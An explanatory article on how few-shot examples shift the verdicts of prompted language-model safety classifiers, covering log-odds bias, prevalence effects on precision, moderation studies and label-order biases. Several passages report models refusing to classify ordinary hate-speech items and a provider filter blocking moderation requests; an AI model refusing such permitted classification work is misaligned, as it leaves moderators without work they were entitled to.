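# When in-context examples make language models worse at safety judgments

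## How a prompted model reaches a safety verdict

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. It can be used as a classifier if the question is phrased so that the next word is the answer. In content moderation, the developer writes a prompt containing a policy and the item to be judged, which may be a post, a request to a chatbot or a chatbot's reply. The developer asks for a one-word verdict on whether the item breaks the policy, then acts on the answer. Many developers also include a few items with the correct verdicts, since examples should make the policy clearer. Examples often do, but in some experiments the same model was less accurate with them than without any.

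Here is a small made-up prompt of this kind:

```
Policy: A comment violates this policy if it threatens a person
or urges others to harm one. Rudeness alone is not a violation.

Comment: Thanks, the recipe worked on the first try.
Violation: No

Comment: I know which bus you take. Watch your back.
Violation: Yes

Comment: Laziest article I have read all year.
Violation: No

Comment: He drinks at the Crown on Fridays. Somebody should break his jaw.
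Violation: Yes

Comment: Keep talking like that and see what happens.
Violation:
```

The prompt ends there, in the middle of a line. The last comment is the one to judge, and the model's output fills the empty slot after it.

Almost every part of this prompt could have been different. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) divides a prompt into a format, a set of examples and an order for those examples, though it tested GPT-3 on tasks such as sorting film reviews, not on safety. A safety prompt also has a policy, and its writer must choose the label words, here "Yes" and "No". *Using Foundation Models to Detect Policy Violations with Minimal Supervision* (Mittal, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives a full-size prompt with the same parts, written at Google for toxic comments. It opens with a definition of toxicity and a numbered list of violations, followed by example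 comments, each with its answer, a short explanation and the clause that the comment breaks.

The model first splits the whole text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. It then computes the probability that each token on the list comes next. After the final "Violation:" most of the probability should go to "Yes" and "No", with a little left for "Maybe", a line break and the other tokens. Mittal and colleagues found that with their prompt the two words together received almost all of the probability. The classifier itself is a few lines of ordinary code around the model that pick whichever of the two words has the higher probability and ignore every other token. If "Yes" gets 0.52, "No" gets 0.44 and all other tokens share 0.04, the code flags the comment.

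Some systems skip the probabilities and read the verdict from the model's written answer. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), a study of posts on the social network Bluesky, uses a table that counts "yes", "Response: yes" and versions with stray line breaks as a yes. If the model always outputs its most probable token and starts with the label word, this is equivalent to comparing the probabilities of the label words.

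The model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, were fixed in training and do not change as it reaches a verdict. The four labelled comments affect the verdict only as text placed before the fifth, and deleting them removes their effect. The usual names for prompts with different numbers of examples come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Zero-shot prompting uses an instruction and no examples, one-shot prompting adds a single example, and few-shot prompting adds several (for GPT-3, typically 10 to 100, as many as would fit).

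### Evidence plus bias

It helps to put the two probabilities on a different scale. Divide the probability of "Yes" by that of "No" and take the natural logarithm, and the result is the log-odds. For 0.52 and 0.44 it is about 0.17. When the two words are equally probable it is zero, so "the higher one wins" turns into "flag if the log-odds are above zero". The useful step is to split that number in two:

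log-odds = evidence from the item + bias from the prompt

The evidence depends on the comment, while the bias is whatever the policy, the examples and the label words contribute regardless of the comment. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) call this "contextual bias" in *Batch Calibration*. Zhao and colleagues measured it directly by putting the string "N/A" where a film review should go. A review with no content should be rated 50% "Positive", but their two-example prompt gave 61.8%, or about +0.48 in log-odds.

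The split comes from Bayes' rule. The odds of "Yes" given a comment equal the odds before the comment is known, multiplied by the ratio of the comment's probability among violations to its probability among harmless comments. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. A prompt that distorts only the prior odds should leave the *ranking* of items intact but still produce wrong verdicts. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) tested for that pattern in GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, with four labelled film reviews in the prompt. A randomly chosen positive review typically outranked a randomly chosen negative one more than 95% of the time, whatever the mix and order of the examples. Yet the average F1 score of the verdicts (explained below) barely reached 0.8. Zhao and colleagues report a similar case with one GPT-3 prompt, which produced many false positives at the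 default cut-off of 50% but reached 94% accuracy with the cut-off at 68%.

This is an interpretation of the studies, not an established law. The evidence for it so far comes from old models and film reviews, and it does not cover some results. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (Gundem, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gap between a model's log-odds and the correct ones has a second component, which varies from item to item, so no constant correction can remove it.

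*When Irrelevant Text Matters* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in models that answer yes/no questions about pictures. The study inserted an unrelated passage into the prompt and compared the log-odds of "Yes" before and after. The new value was roughly *a* times the old one plus *b*. For one model on one test, *a* was 0.55 and *b* was −1.05, so the passage added a bias towards "No" and also shrank the original log-odds by almost half. An answer needed log-odds of about 1.9 without the passage (87% "Yes") to remain a "Yes" with it. The study tested irrelevant text rather than labelled examples, and picture questions rather than moderation, but its result is a good reason to distinguish two kinds of damage. A prompt can move the threshold, meaning how much evidence of harm the classifier needs before it flags an item. It can also weaken discrimination, meaning how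 well the classifier separates harmful from harmless items at any threshold.

Even the mild version, a pure change in bias, is enough to change verdicts. Suppose that "Keep talking like that and see what happens" carries evidence of +0.3. It sounds like a threat, but people also say it in jest. Suppose the prompt's bias is −0.1, and that swapping one of the four examples for another makes it −0.5. (All the numbers here are invented.)

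| Comment | Evidence | Log-odds at bias −0.1 | Log-odds at bias −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'll be at your door tonight with a bat | +4.0 | +3.9 (98% "Yes"): flag | +3.5 (97% "Yes"): flag |
| Keep talking like that and see what happens | +0.3 | +0.2 (55% "Yes"): flag | −0.2 (45% "Yes"): no flag |
| Lovely photo | −4.0 | −4.1 (2% "Yes"): no flag | −4.5 (1% "Yes"): no flag |

The middle comment is identical in both columns, but its verdict flips. The outer two are barely affected. Wang and colleagues also found that the answers that changed were mostly those whose log-odds started close to zero. So a test set full of blatant threats and obvious pleasantries can make a prompt look stable when it isn't.

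### Counting the errors

A classifier's false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags, and its miss rate is the share of harmful items it lets through. Recall is the share of harmful items it catches, or one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually harmful. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, twice their product divided by their sum, and is low whenever either of them is low.

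Precision depends on how common harmful material is. The table below is for a classifier that catches 20 of the 25 harmful posts in a stream of 1,000. Its recall is 80% throughout, and only the false-alarm rate changes.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms among the 975 harmless posts | Precision | F1 | Precision if half of all posts were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 67% | 0.73 | 99% |
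| 5% | 49 | 29% | 0.43 | 94% |
| 10% | 98 | 17% | 0.28 | 89% |

In a stream where 2.5% of posts are violations, four extra false alarms per hundred harmless posts change the flagged posts a moderator reviews from mostly real violations to mostly harmless posts. On a test set with equal numbers of violations and harmless posts, the same change lowers precision by five points and is easy to overlook. Plain accuracy is an even worse guide, because a classifier that never flags anything scores 97.5% on this stream.

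The figure of 25 in 1,000 is realistic. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, judged 1,000 random Bluesky posts by hand and found 2.7% unsafe. They then gave Bluesky's policy, without examples, to several current general-purpose models. On the random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67, for an F1 of 0.60. GPT-5.6 had a precision of 0.31 and an F1 of 0.41. Bluesky's own moderation system made no false alarms on these posts but caught only 12% of the unsafe ones, for an F1 of 0.22. In a second set, of posts that Bluesky had already labelled, the researchers judged 84% unsafe, and both models had an F1 of 0.92. Some of that difference may come from the posts themselves, since the ones Bluesky catches are presumably more blatant, but much of it comes from prevalence, the share of harmful items in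 the stream.

### Prompted models and guard models

Everything so far describes a *prompt-based guardrail*, a general-purpose model that a prompt turns into a moderator. The alternative is a *guard model*, which developers fine-tune (train further, changing its weights) to label content as safe or unsafe. An early example is Meta's Llama Guard, which ran in *Llama Guard* (2023) with a list of harm categories in its prompt and no examples. In *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google trained models of three sizes to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a text violates a stated principle. The small model in *Shieldstral* (2026) is more recent and was trained much more heavily, on about 54 million samples.

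The last step is much the same for guard models and prompted general models. Shieldstral's score is the probability of "yes" after discarding every token except "yes" and "no". The cut-off is 0.5, which corresponds to log-odds of zero. *Granite Guardian* (2024) first adds up the probabilities of the different spellings of each word. A guard model has trained on many thousands of labelled items, so it has less need of examples in the prompt. A prompted general model has only its general training and the prompt, so developers are more tempted to give it examples, and most of the trouble with examples arises with these models.

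The evidence is mixed on whether guard models are more reliable than prompted general-purpose models. The ShieldGemma Team reported that their middle-sized model beat a prompted GPT-4 by 6.4% on F1, though partly on test data from the same source as its training data. Majumdar and colleagues found the reverse on random Bluesky posts. A recent Llama Guard scored an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in the prompt, against 0.44 for the general-purpose model it was built on. Shieldstral scored 0.13, against 0.35 for its general-purpose counterpart. It caught nearly all the unsafe posts but flagged a third of all posts.

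The two families are also less distinct than they were. OpenAI trained the models described in its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) specifically for safety labelling, but it trained them to reason from whatever policy the developer supplies, much as a prompted general model would.

### Why examples looked like a safe bet

The expectation that examples help goes back to the GPT-3 paper, in which Brown and colleagues compared zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompting across dozens of tests. Accuracy tended to rise with the number of examples. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. On WebQuestions, another question set, it got 14.4%, 25.3% and 41.5%. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot accuracy also rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy did, which suggested that better models would benefit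 more from examples.

LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, was an exception in the same paper. One example lowered GPT-3's accuracy from 76.2% to 72.5%, and only a longer series raised it to 86.4%. The zero-shot prompt had a different layout, so the comparison is not quite clean. Brown and colleagues guessed that the model needs several examples to recognise the pattern, in this case that the answer is exactly one word.

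That guess suggests a reason for caution about examples in safety prompts. In a trivia quiz, examples can show the model what an answer looks like, and the answer to one question is rarely the answer to the next. A yes/no verdict has very little format to learn, and the answers in the examples are the same words the model has to choose between, so a tendency to repeat them directly biases its verdict.

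Mittal and colleagues' toxic-comment prompt was tested on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments. A 540-billion-parameter Google model averaged 80.1% accuracy over the two classes with the policy alone and 80.5% with the examples added. The examples lowered the miss rate from 26.9% to 22.6% but raised the false-alarm rate from 13.0% to 16.5%, which is roughly what would happen if they shifted the model's bias towards "Yes". If those rates held on the stream of 1,000 posts with 25 harmful ones, the examples would catch one more harmful post but also cause 34 more false alarms, and precision would drop from about 13% to 11%.

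## What happens to safety classification when examples are added

The toxic-comment prompt provides only one comparison, with an older model and a balanced test set. Majumdar and colleagues published a larger and newer comparison, the Bluesky study, in September 2026, along with ModerationBench, a benchmark of 4,000 posts, many of them with images. Two of the researchers judged every post against Bluesky's label definitions, and a third settled most of their disagreements.

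The posts form four sets of 1,000. One set is random, and another contains posts that Bluesky had already labelled. A third contains near misses, which resemble the labelled posts but which Bluesky had not labelled. The researchers judged 35% of these unsafe. The last set comes from news outlets, universities, government bodies and similar accounts, and all of its posts are safe.

### Examples in place of a policy

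The study asked whether models moderate better from written rules or from past decisions. It used three kinds of prompt:

- label descriptions alone, with about a sentence for each label, such as "rude", "threat" or "porn" (242 words in total);
- the full policy, which adds Bluesky's community guidelines and detailed rules on what each label covers (about 3,000 words);
- examples, which means the label descriptions again, then ten posts for each of nine harm labels and ten safe posts, all with their verdicts.

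The example prompt leaves out the guidelines and the detailed rules, because a hundred posts with images already strained the models' limits on prompt length. So comparing it with the full policy shows what happens when examples *replace* rules. The prompt with label descriptions alone is a better baseline for measuring what examples *add*. Several models, including Gemini 3.5 and Gemma 4 (a Google model whose weights anyone can download), had a higher F1 on the random posts with well-chosen examples than with this baseline, and detailed rules raised F1 for every model.

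The well-chosen examples were what the study calls prototypes. To find them, the researchers turned each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts posts with similar content close together. They averaged the embeddings of all posts with a given label and took the ten posts nearest to that average, so a prototype is a typical case of its label. These are the results on the random posts for the three models that did best with examples:

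| Model | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 | Posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | Full policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | about 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 | Prototypes | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | Full policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | about 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | Prototypes | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 7.8% |
| Gemma 4 | Full policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | about 3.8% |
| Gemma 4 | Prototypes | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 7.1% |

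(The flagging rates marked "about" follow from the precision and recall.)

GPT-5.6 and Gemma 4 caught more harmful posts with prototypes than with the policy, but they also raised more false alarms, so the two approaches have nearly equal F1 scores. The recall figures fit a set with 24 harmful posts, which matches the 2.4% harmful rate in the study's appendix (the main text gives 2.7%). On that count, GPT-5.6 caught 14 harmful posts with the policy and 21 with prototypes, while its false alarms rose from about 31 to 57. Gemma 4 went from 16 to 22 harmful posts caught and from about 22 to 49 false alarms. Gemini 3.5's results barely changed.

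Whether that is a loss depends on how bad it is to miss a harmful post. A platform that worries about threats might gladly review 26 more harmless posts to find seven more harmful ones, but one that removes posts automatically would not want to take down that many harmless posts for the same gain. Six or seven posts is also a small number to base any conclusion on.

The near misses include a larger number of harmful posts and show the same pattern. GPT-5.6's recall rose from 0.86 to 0.95, while its precision fell from 0.72 to 0.63. It flagged 52% of the near misses, though only 35% were unsafe. Gemma 4's recall rose by 0.10 and its precision fell by 0.05. On the posts that Bluesky had already labelled, no model's F1 changed by more than 0.01.

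Among the posts Bluesky had labelled, Majumdar and colleagues found 27 that Gemma 4 judged safe when given the full policy but harmful when given prototypes instead. The human verdict was also safe for 22 of them. Many of the 27 contained mild insults, swearing, political argument or pop-culture references, and one read "Performative horseshit".

Some of the extra flagging may come from how the examples were chosen and labelled. Nine tenths of them were harmful, compared with fewer than 3% of posts in the stream, and models tend to favour the label that appears most often in their examples (majority-label bias). The labels also came from Bluesky's moderation. The researchers disagreed with it on about one labelled post in six, so some of the examples were probably mislabelled.

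Results for the open-weight models, such as Gemma 4, are harder to interpret because a hundred examples did not fit into one prompt. These models instead judged each post three times, once each for sexual, graphic and hostile content, and a post was flagged if any of the three calls labeled it harmful. This gives a model three chances to raise a false alarm. If each call independently flagged 2% of harmless posts, the three together would flag almost 6%. The split can't be the whole explanation for the shift, since the study describes the split only for open-weight models and GPT-5.6 shifted about as much as Gemma 4.

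### Examples that resemble the post

The study also chose examples in two other ways. One was to draw ten posts per label at random. The other was to find, for each new post, the ten most similar past posts under every label. This last method worked worst of the three, although the closest precedents might seem the most useful. Across the ten models tested, the average false-alarm rate on the random posts was 13.6% with prototypes, 17.2% with randomly chosen examples and 28.7% with similar ones.

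| Model | Random posts flagged with prototypes | Random posts flagged with similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 28.1% | 55.1% |
| Llama 4 | 23.1% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-VL (reasoning version) | 20.9% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 21.8% | 33.2% |

With similar examples, Llama 4 flagged about half of the 1,000 posts from an ordinary social media feed, which makes it useless as a classifier. Only about 25 of the posts are harmful, so its precision can't be above roughly 5%, and its F1 can't be above about 0.1 even if it caught every harmful post. With prototypes, the limit on its F1 is about 0.2. With the full policy, Llama 4 flagged 6.7% of posts and had an F1 of 0.44. Qwen3.5's F1 fell from 0.52 with the full policy to at most about 0.2 with prototypes. These are the clearest cases of damage in the study, though the comparison is with the full policy and not with label descriptions alone. Gemini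 3.5 was again the exception and flagged less than 6% of posts with every kind of example.

Much of the over-flagging involved the label "rude", which accounted for 523 false alarms across all models with prototypes and 1,247 with similar examples. Majumdar and colleagues suspect that the models matched superficial wording or imagery, which would mean they copied the label of an example that only looked similar. Llama 4 flagged 31% of the safe accounts' posts when given similar examples, compared with 2% when given the full policy.

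Adding examples also made classification slower and more expensive. Running Gemini 3.5 over the whole benchmark cost $41 with the full policy, $113 with prototypes and $494 with similar examples. For GPT-5.6, the costs were $63, $2,001 and $2,553. Gemma 4, on the researchers' own hardware, slowed from about one second per post to six with prototypes and almost 15 with similar examples. A server can process a fixed set of examples once and reuse the result, but similar examples change with every post.

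Adding examples also led to blocked requests, but only for Gemini 3.5. Google's own filter, which screens requests before they reach the model, blocked 11.4% of those about posts that Bluesky had labelled. With written policies, the refusal rate on those posts had peaked at 0.7%. The filter was probably reacting to the examples, which were themselves explicit.

### Earlier studies where examples did little

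Doubts about using examples in content moderation arose soon after few-shot prompting did. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) tested hate speech detection in five languages, with 500 hateful and 500 non-hateful tweets per language. It compared prompts with no examples to prompts with four and concluded that the models did not use the examples effectively.

Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *SLM-Mod*, ran a similar comparison with stronger models on comments from Reddit. The correct answer for each comment was the decision of that community's human moderators, who had removed half of the comments tested. The prompt contained the comment, the comment before it and the community's rules. Across 15 communities, GPT-4o without examples caught only 45% of the removed comments, with a precision of 76%.

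The researchers then added two or four randomly chosen examples for the five communities where the models had done best. The accuracy of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini either fell or rose by less than four points. Command R+, a model from Cohere, gained more than four points in most cases, but its average accuracy was still lower than GPT-4o's.

The number of examples greatly affected GPT-4o-mini's accuracy but barely affected the other models'. GPT-4o-mini averaged 68.3% across the five communities with two examples and 72.8% with four, and its accuracy on the politics community rose from 62.1% to 69.8%. GPT-4o stayed at 75.4%. Chance may have played a part, because if the examples were drawn without regard to their labels, half of all two-example prompts would contain two examples with the same label. The study reports only accuracy for this experiment, so we can't tell whether the examples changed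 the misses, the false alarms or both.

Zhan and colleagues point out that their result agrees with an earlier one on hate speech. They report that Guo and colleagues (2023) compared several prompting methods and found that few-shot prompting performed worst.

A third result comes from a model that barely functioned as a classifier to begin with. Prome, Tamiti and Barua (2025), in *Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection*, tested Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023, on 500 texts each in Bengali, English, German and Hindi. (They translated the other three languages into English first.) Without examples, the model mostly refused to classify the texts, apparently because the request itself mentioned hate speech. Its F1, averaged over the two classes in proportion to their size, was as follows:

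| Prompt | Bengali | English | German | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 33.9 | 38.3 | 33.2 | 34.6 |
| 4 examples | 33.1 | 33.6 | 33.1 | 36.0 |
| 8 examples | 34.5 | 35.5 | 37.4 | 39.2 |
| 16 examples | 38.4 | 43.2 | 37.1 | 39.4 |
| No examples, but definitions of hate speech and non-hate speech | 39.6 | 52.6 | 40.0 | 41.4 |

Adding four examples did not help, and it lowered the English score by almost five points. Adding sixteen helped a little, but adding two definitions helped more in every language. None of these scores is good enough for real use, so the table is better evidence of how to get a reluctant model to answer than of how well it recognises hate speech.

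### Studies where examples helped

However, the survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) concludes that few-shot prompting can make general-purpose models as good at detecting hate speech as models fine-tuned for the task.

The largest gains are in *Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2024). The paper is mostly about training small detectors for implicit hate speech, which insults a group without openly hateful words. An appendix reports tests of four general-purpose models on two datasets, using 1,000 texts, half hateful and half harmless. The few-shot prompt had only two randomly chosen examples, one hateful and one not.

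| Model | First dataset: F1 without → with examples | Second dataset: F1 without → with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 15.8 → 72.2 | 26.7 → 67.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.4 → 73.2 | 37.6 → 72.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.9 → 77.0 | 57.8 → 73.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.0 → 75.3 | 74.0 → 76.1 |

All eight scores went up, but some were surprisingly low to begin with. If this F1 averages the two classes, as the F1 used elsewhere in the paper does, a program that always gave the same answer would score 33 on this test. Without examples, Claude 3 Haiku scored far below that, and Llama 3 8B only slightly above it. Many of Haiku's replies were probably refusals or in a format the scoring code could not read, rather than misjudgments of hate speech, and the two examples showed it how to answer. This explanation is a guess, because the paper does not report refusals. The models that already worked without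 examples gained two or three points, except Llama 3 70B on the second dataset, which gained 15.

In *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms*, Bonagiri, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to classify YouTube videos as harmful or harmless by title, again with equal numbers of each. Without examples, four models scored a more ordinary 65% to 70%. The researchers then added 8 to 14 examples, chosen to resemble the title being classified and to cover its different aspects, and reported gains of 5 to 10 points. GPT-4o-mini rose from about 69% to 78.6% and GPT-3.5 from 70% to 78.3%, but the paper's detailed figures show a gain of only about two points for Llama 2 13B.

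The prompt without examples told the model to classify videos as harmful or harmless but never defined "harmful". In this dataset the word covers celebrity gossip, video game footage and titles that promise a "top 10", along with hate speech and self-injury. That range would be hard to guess from the word alone, but a few labelled titles make it clear. Bonagiri and colleagues added definitions of the harm categories only to prompts that already had examples, where the extra gain was at most 0.37 points. Definitions without examples might therefore have helped as much as the examples did.

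The same paper repeated the test on two other datasets, with eight examples. On a hate speech dataset, GPT-4o-mini rose from 77.1% to 94.4%, while GPT-3.5 started at 91.6% and ended between 90.9% and 92.4%, depending on how the researchers picked the examples. On Jigsaw, a dataset of toxic comments, GPT-3.5 improved from about 65% to about 71%, but GPT-4o-mini fell from about 75% to 73%. Another table in the paper shows GPT-4o-mini gaining 17 points on Jigsaw, from 71.5% to 88.5%. The paper does not explain the difference, so neither result is strong evidence of whether examples help or harm GPT-4o-mini on this dataset.

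Examples also helped in *Case as Judge* (November 2026), where a fixed set of examples beat zero-shot prompting in all five categories: safe, sexual, hate, violence and shocking. Precision rose by 10 to 20 points and recall by 9 to 22, whereas for GPT-5.6 and Gemma 4 on Bluesky, recall rose but precision fell. But zero-shot performance was low here too, with precision and recall around 50%.

### Why the results differ

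The designs have little in common, as this comparison shows:

| Study | Harmful share of the test | Prompt without examples | Examples | Effect of the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and colleagues, random posts | 2–3% | Full policy | 100 prototypes, replacing most of the policy | F1 from −5 to +1 points (three best models) |
| Zhan and colleagues | 50% | Community rules | 2 or 4, random | Accuracy down, or up by less than 4 points (GPT-4o models) |
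| Prome and colleagues | Varies by language | Bare request | 4, 8 or 16 | F1 from −5 to +5 points |
| Kim and colleagues | 50% | Task description | 1 per class, random | F1 from +2 to +56 points |
| Bonagiri and colleagues, YouTube | 50% | Bare request | 8 to 14, similar to the item | Accuracy from about +2 to +10 points |

The studies may disagree partly because their test sets contain different shares of harmful posts. Extra false alarms lower the score less on a balanced set than on one where most posts are harmless. On the random Bluesky posts, Gemma 4 caught 67% of harmful posts and wrongly flagged about 2.3% of harmless ones with the full policy, compared with 92% and 5.0% with prototypes. On a balanced test set, those rates would give 82% accuracy with the policy and 93% with prototypes, and a paper could fairly report that examples added 11 points. On the actual stream, Gemma 4's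 F1 fell by 0.05. GPT-5.6's accuracy would rise from 78% to 91% on the balanced test, while its F1 on the stream changed by only 0.01. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from what the studies measured rather than from what examples do. This can't explain all of it, since Zhan and colleagues also used a balanced test and found little benefit.

Starting accuracy may also help explain how much examples change a model's performance. The huge gains all went to models that did badly without examples, while models that started above 70% typically moved a few points up or down. This is partly because a model at 92% can gain at most 8 points. But low scores can have different causes, and examples don't fix all of them. Examples greatly improved Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy, but Llama 2 7B's stayed in the thirties with four or eight examples.

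The benefit of examples may also depend on what the prompt already contains. On the YouTube titles, where the model had no definition of harm, examples added up to about 10 points. They helped GPT-4o much less on Reddit, where the prompt listed the community's rules. Mittal and colleagues gained only 0.4 points when they added examples to Google's toxic-comment prompt, which already included a detailed policy. A reasonable interpretation is that examples and written rules carry much of the same information, so whichever is added second helps less. Command R+ doesn't fit this interpretation well, because it had the Reddit rules and still gained more than four points in most cases.

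The results on choosing examples by similarity also seem to conflict. Similar examples raised accuracy on the YouTube titles, where they were the only kind tested, but did worse than prototypes or random examples on the Bluesky posts. The two studies used similarity differently, though. For the YouTube titles, Bonagiri and colleagues chose the most relevant examples regardless of label. If most of the titles that resemble a new one are harmful, that is a useful hint, and accuracy generally fell when the researchers forced equal numbers from each class. For the Bluesky posts, the number of examples per label was fixed. A harmless joke containing a swear word was shown with the ten most similar posts from each of the nine harm labels, including "rude" and threats, and only ten safe posts. Because the mix of labels was the same for every post, it gave no hint about which label was right. This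 could explain the difference, but neither study tested it by running both methods on the same posts.

The choice of model surely matters too, although the studies differ on how. In the implicit hate study, small models gained most from examples. On Bluesky, examples made almost no difference to Gemini 3.5, while several open-weight models flagged a fifth to a half of all posts. The older studies used models from 2023 and 2024, so their results may not apply to current ones.

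Several of these studies compared models, or ways of choosing examples, on the same test items, but none of them isolated how the effect of examples changes with the harmful share of the test set or with a written policy in the prompt. The most useful missing experiment, and one of the simplest, would be to give a current model the full policy and measure its errors on a natural stream of posts with and without a few examples. Majumdar and colleagues had the model, the policy and the stream, but never put the full policy and the examples in the same prompt.

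## The balance and order of the labels in the examples

The balance of labels in a set of examples and the order of the examples can both change a model's verdict on a new item, even when every example is correct. Majority-label bias is the tendency to predict the most frequent label. In a safety prompt, it should cause false alarms when most examples are harmful and misses when most are safe. *Recency bias* is the tendency to predict the label of the examples nearest the end of the prompt. Most direct measurements of these biases come from other tasks, such as classifying film reviews.

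### Film reviews and GPT-3

Zhao and colleagues named both biases and measured them on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. They gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled examples, varied how many were positive and where the positive ones appeared, and counted how often the model answered "Positive". Half of the test sentences were positive, so an unbiased classifier would give that answer about half the time.

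When one label outnumbered the other, the model usually predicted the more common label far too often. When there were two examples of each, putting the positive ones first and the negative ones last produced mostly "Negative" answers. The order can also outweigh the majority. When three positive examples were followed by one negative example, nearly 90% of the predictions were "Negative".

The researchers drew ten sets of four examples and tried each set in all 24 possible orders. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%. With only two examples, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when it came second.

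The same tendency appeared in a task without fixed classes, where the model completed statements such as "Obama was born in". Given four examples, it repeated one of their answers 50.2% of the time, although a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time. It overpredicted the answers from the first two examples by about 8 percentage points each, the third by 14 and the fourth by 16.

A single example is the extreme case of imbalance, because all the examples then have the same label. Zhao and colleagues found that the model often just repeated it, and they blame this for many of the cases where one example was worse than none. Here are the small model's accuracies on six classification datasets:

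| Dataset | No examples | 1 example | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (4 news topics) | 44.7% | 33.0% | 43.3% | 50.8% |
| TREC (6 types of question) | 31.0% | 24.3% | 25.8% | 29.3% |
| CB (does a statement follow from a text? 3 answers) | 44.6% | 33.8% | 43.5% | 43.9% |
| RTE (the same, 2 answers) | 44.8% | 49.6% | 44.0% | 49.2% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 57.2% | 67.3% | 59.1% | 54.0% |
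| DBPedia (14 topics) | 36.0% | 25.9% | 61.0% | 72.6% |

Eleven of the 18 few-shot scores are below the zero-shot score for the same dataset. The full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored below its zero-shot result in only one of 18 cases, on TREC with eight examples (45.6% against 47.4%). Its score on film reviews rose from 71.6% without examples to 95.6% with eight.

The table doesn't show how much of the drop in scores came from the labels. Each few-shot score is an average over five random sets of examples. The researchers didn't balance the labels in these sets, so the sets differed in both content and label mix. Even without examples, the small model scored close to chance on some of these tasks (chance on RTE is about 50%).

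*How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) proposes a mechanism for the majority effect. Language models combine information from earlier tokens through a step called attention, which gives each token a weight. In this account, each label in the examples contributes to the prediction according to its weight, so a label that occurs three times contributes three times. The study labelled examples "foo" and "bar" and found that removing one "foo" example lowered the total weight on "foo" and raised the weight on "bar". This result is consistent with the account but isn't strong evidence for it, because attention weights always add up to one, so removing a label was likely to have that effect whether or not the account is correct.

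### One set of examples in 24 orders

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of order alone. They put four film-review examples, two positive and two negative, in all 24 possible orders and tried each on four sizes of GPT-2 and several sizes of GPT-3. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. The largest models' accuracy varied much less between orders on film reviews, but not on classifying sentences as subjective or objective. Adding more examples raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation between orders.

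Most of the bad orders led the model to give nearly everything the same label, which matches what Zhao and colleagues saw. A developer can therefore often detect a bad order by counting the verdicts, without any labelled test data.

A good order for one model was often a bad order for another. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the second largest. Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy for each model and compared the rankings. The rank correlation between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion versions of GPT-3 was 0.05, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

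They then ranked the six possible label patterns, such as positive-negative-negative-positive, and those rankings did not carry over between models either. If recency bias worked the same way in every model, the same patterns should have done well in all of them. So a rule such as "always end on a safe example" may improve one model's judgments but worsen another's, or those of the same model after an upgrade.

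Lu and colleagues' method for choosing an order needs no labelled data beyond the examples:

1. Put the examples in every possible order, or in a sample of orders if there are too many.
2. Let the model continue each prompt, so that it writes new items in the same style. Pool these items and throw away the labels the model gave them, which may be wrong.
3. Classify all the pooled items with each order, and score the order by the entropy of its predictions.
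4. Keep the orders with the highest scores (the researchers kept four of 24).

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread. The main version of the score, GlobalE, uses the share *p* of items that receive each label:

GlobalE = −Σ *p* log *p*

The sum runs over the labels. With two labels and logarithms to base 2, an even split scores 1, a 90:10 split scores 0.47, and an order that gives every item the same label scores 0. The second version, LocalE, computes the entropy of the label probabilities for each item and averages it over the items. This penalises orders that make the model extremely confident about every item.

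Across eleven classification datasets, GlobalE improved accuracy by 13% on average relative to using all orders, and LocalE by 9.6%. The results on film reviews show where the gains came from:

| Model | Average over all orders | Four orders chosen by GlobalE | Four best orders in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | 58.9% | 63.8% | 73.5% |
| GPT-2, 0.8 billion | 74.5% | 84.8% | 88.9% |
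| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 66.8% | 81.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 78.0% | 80.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 93.9% | 93.9% | 94.7% |

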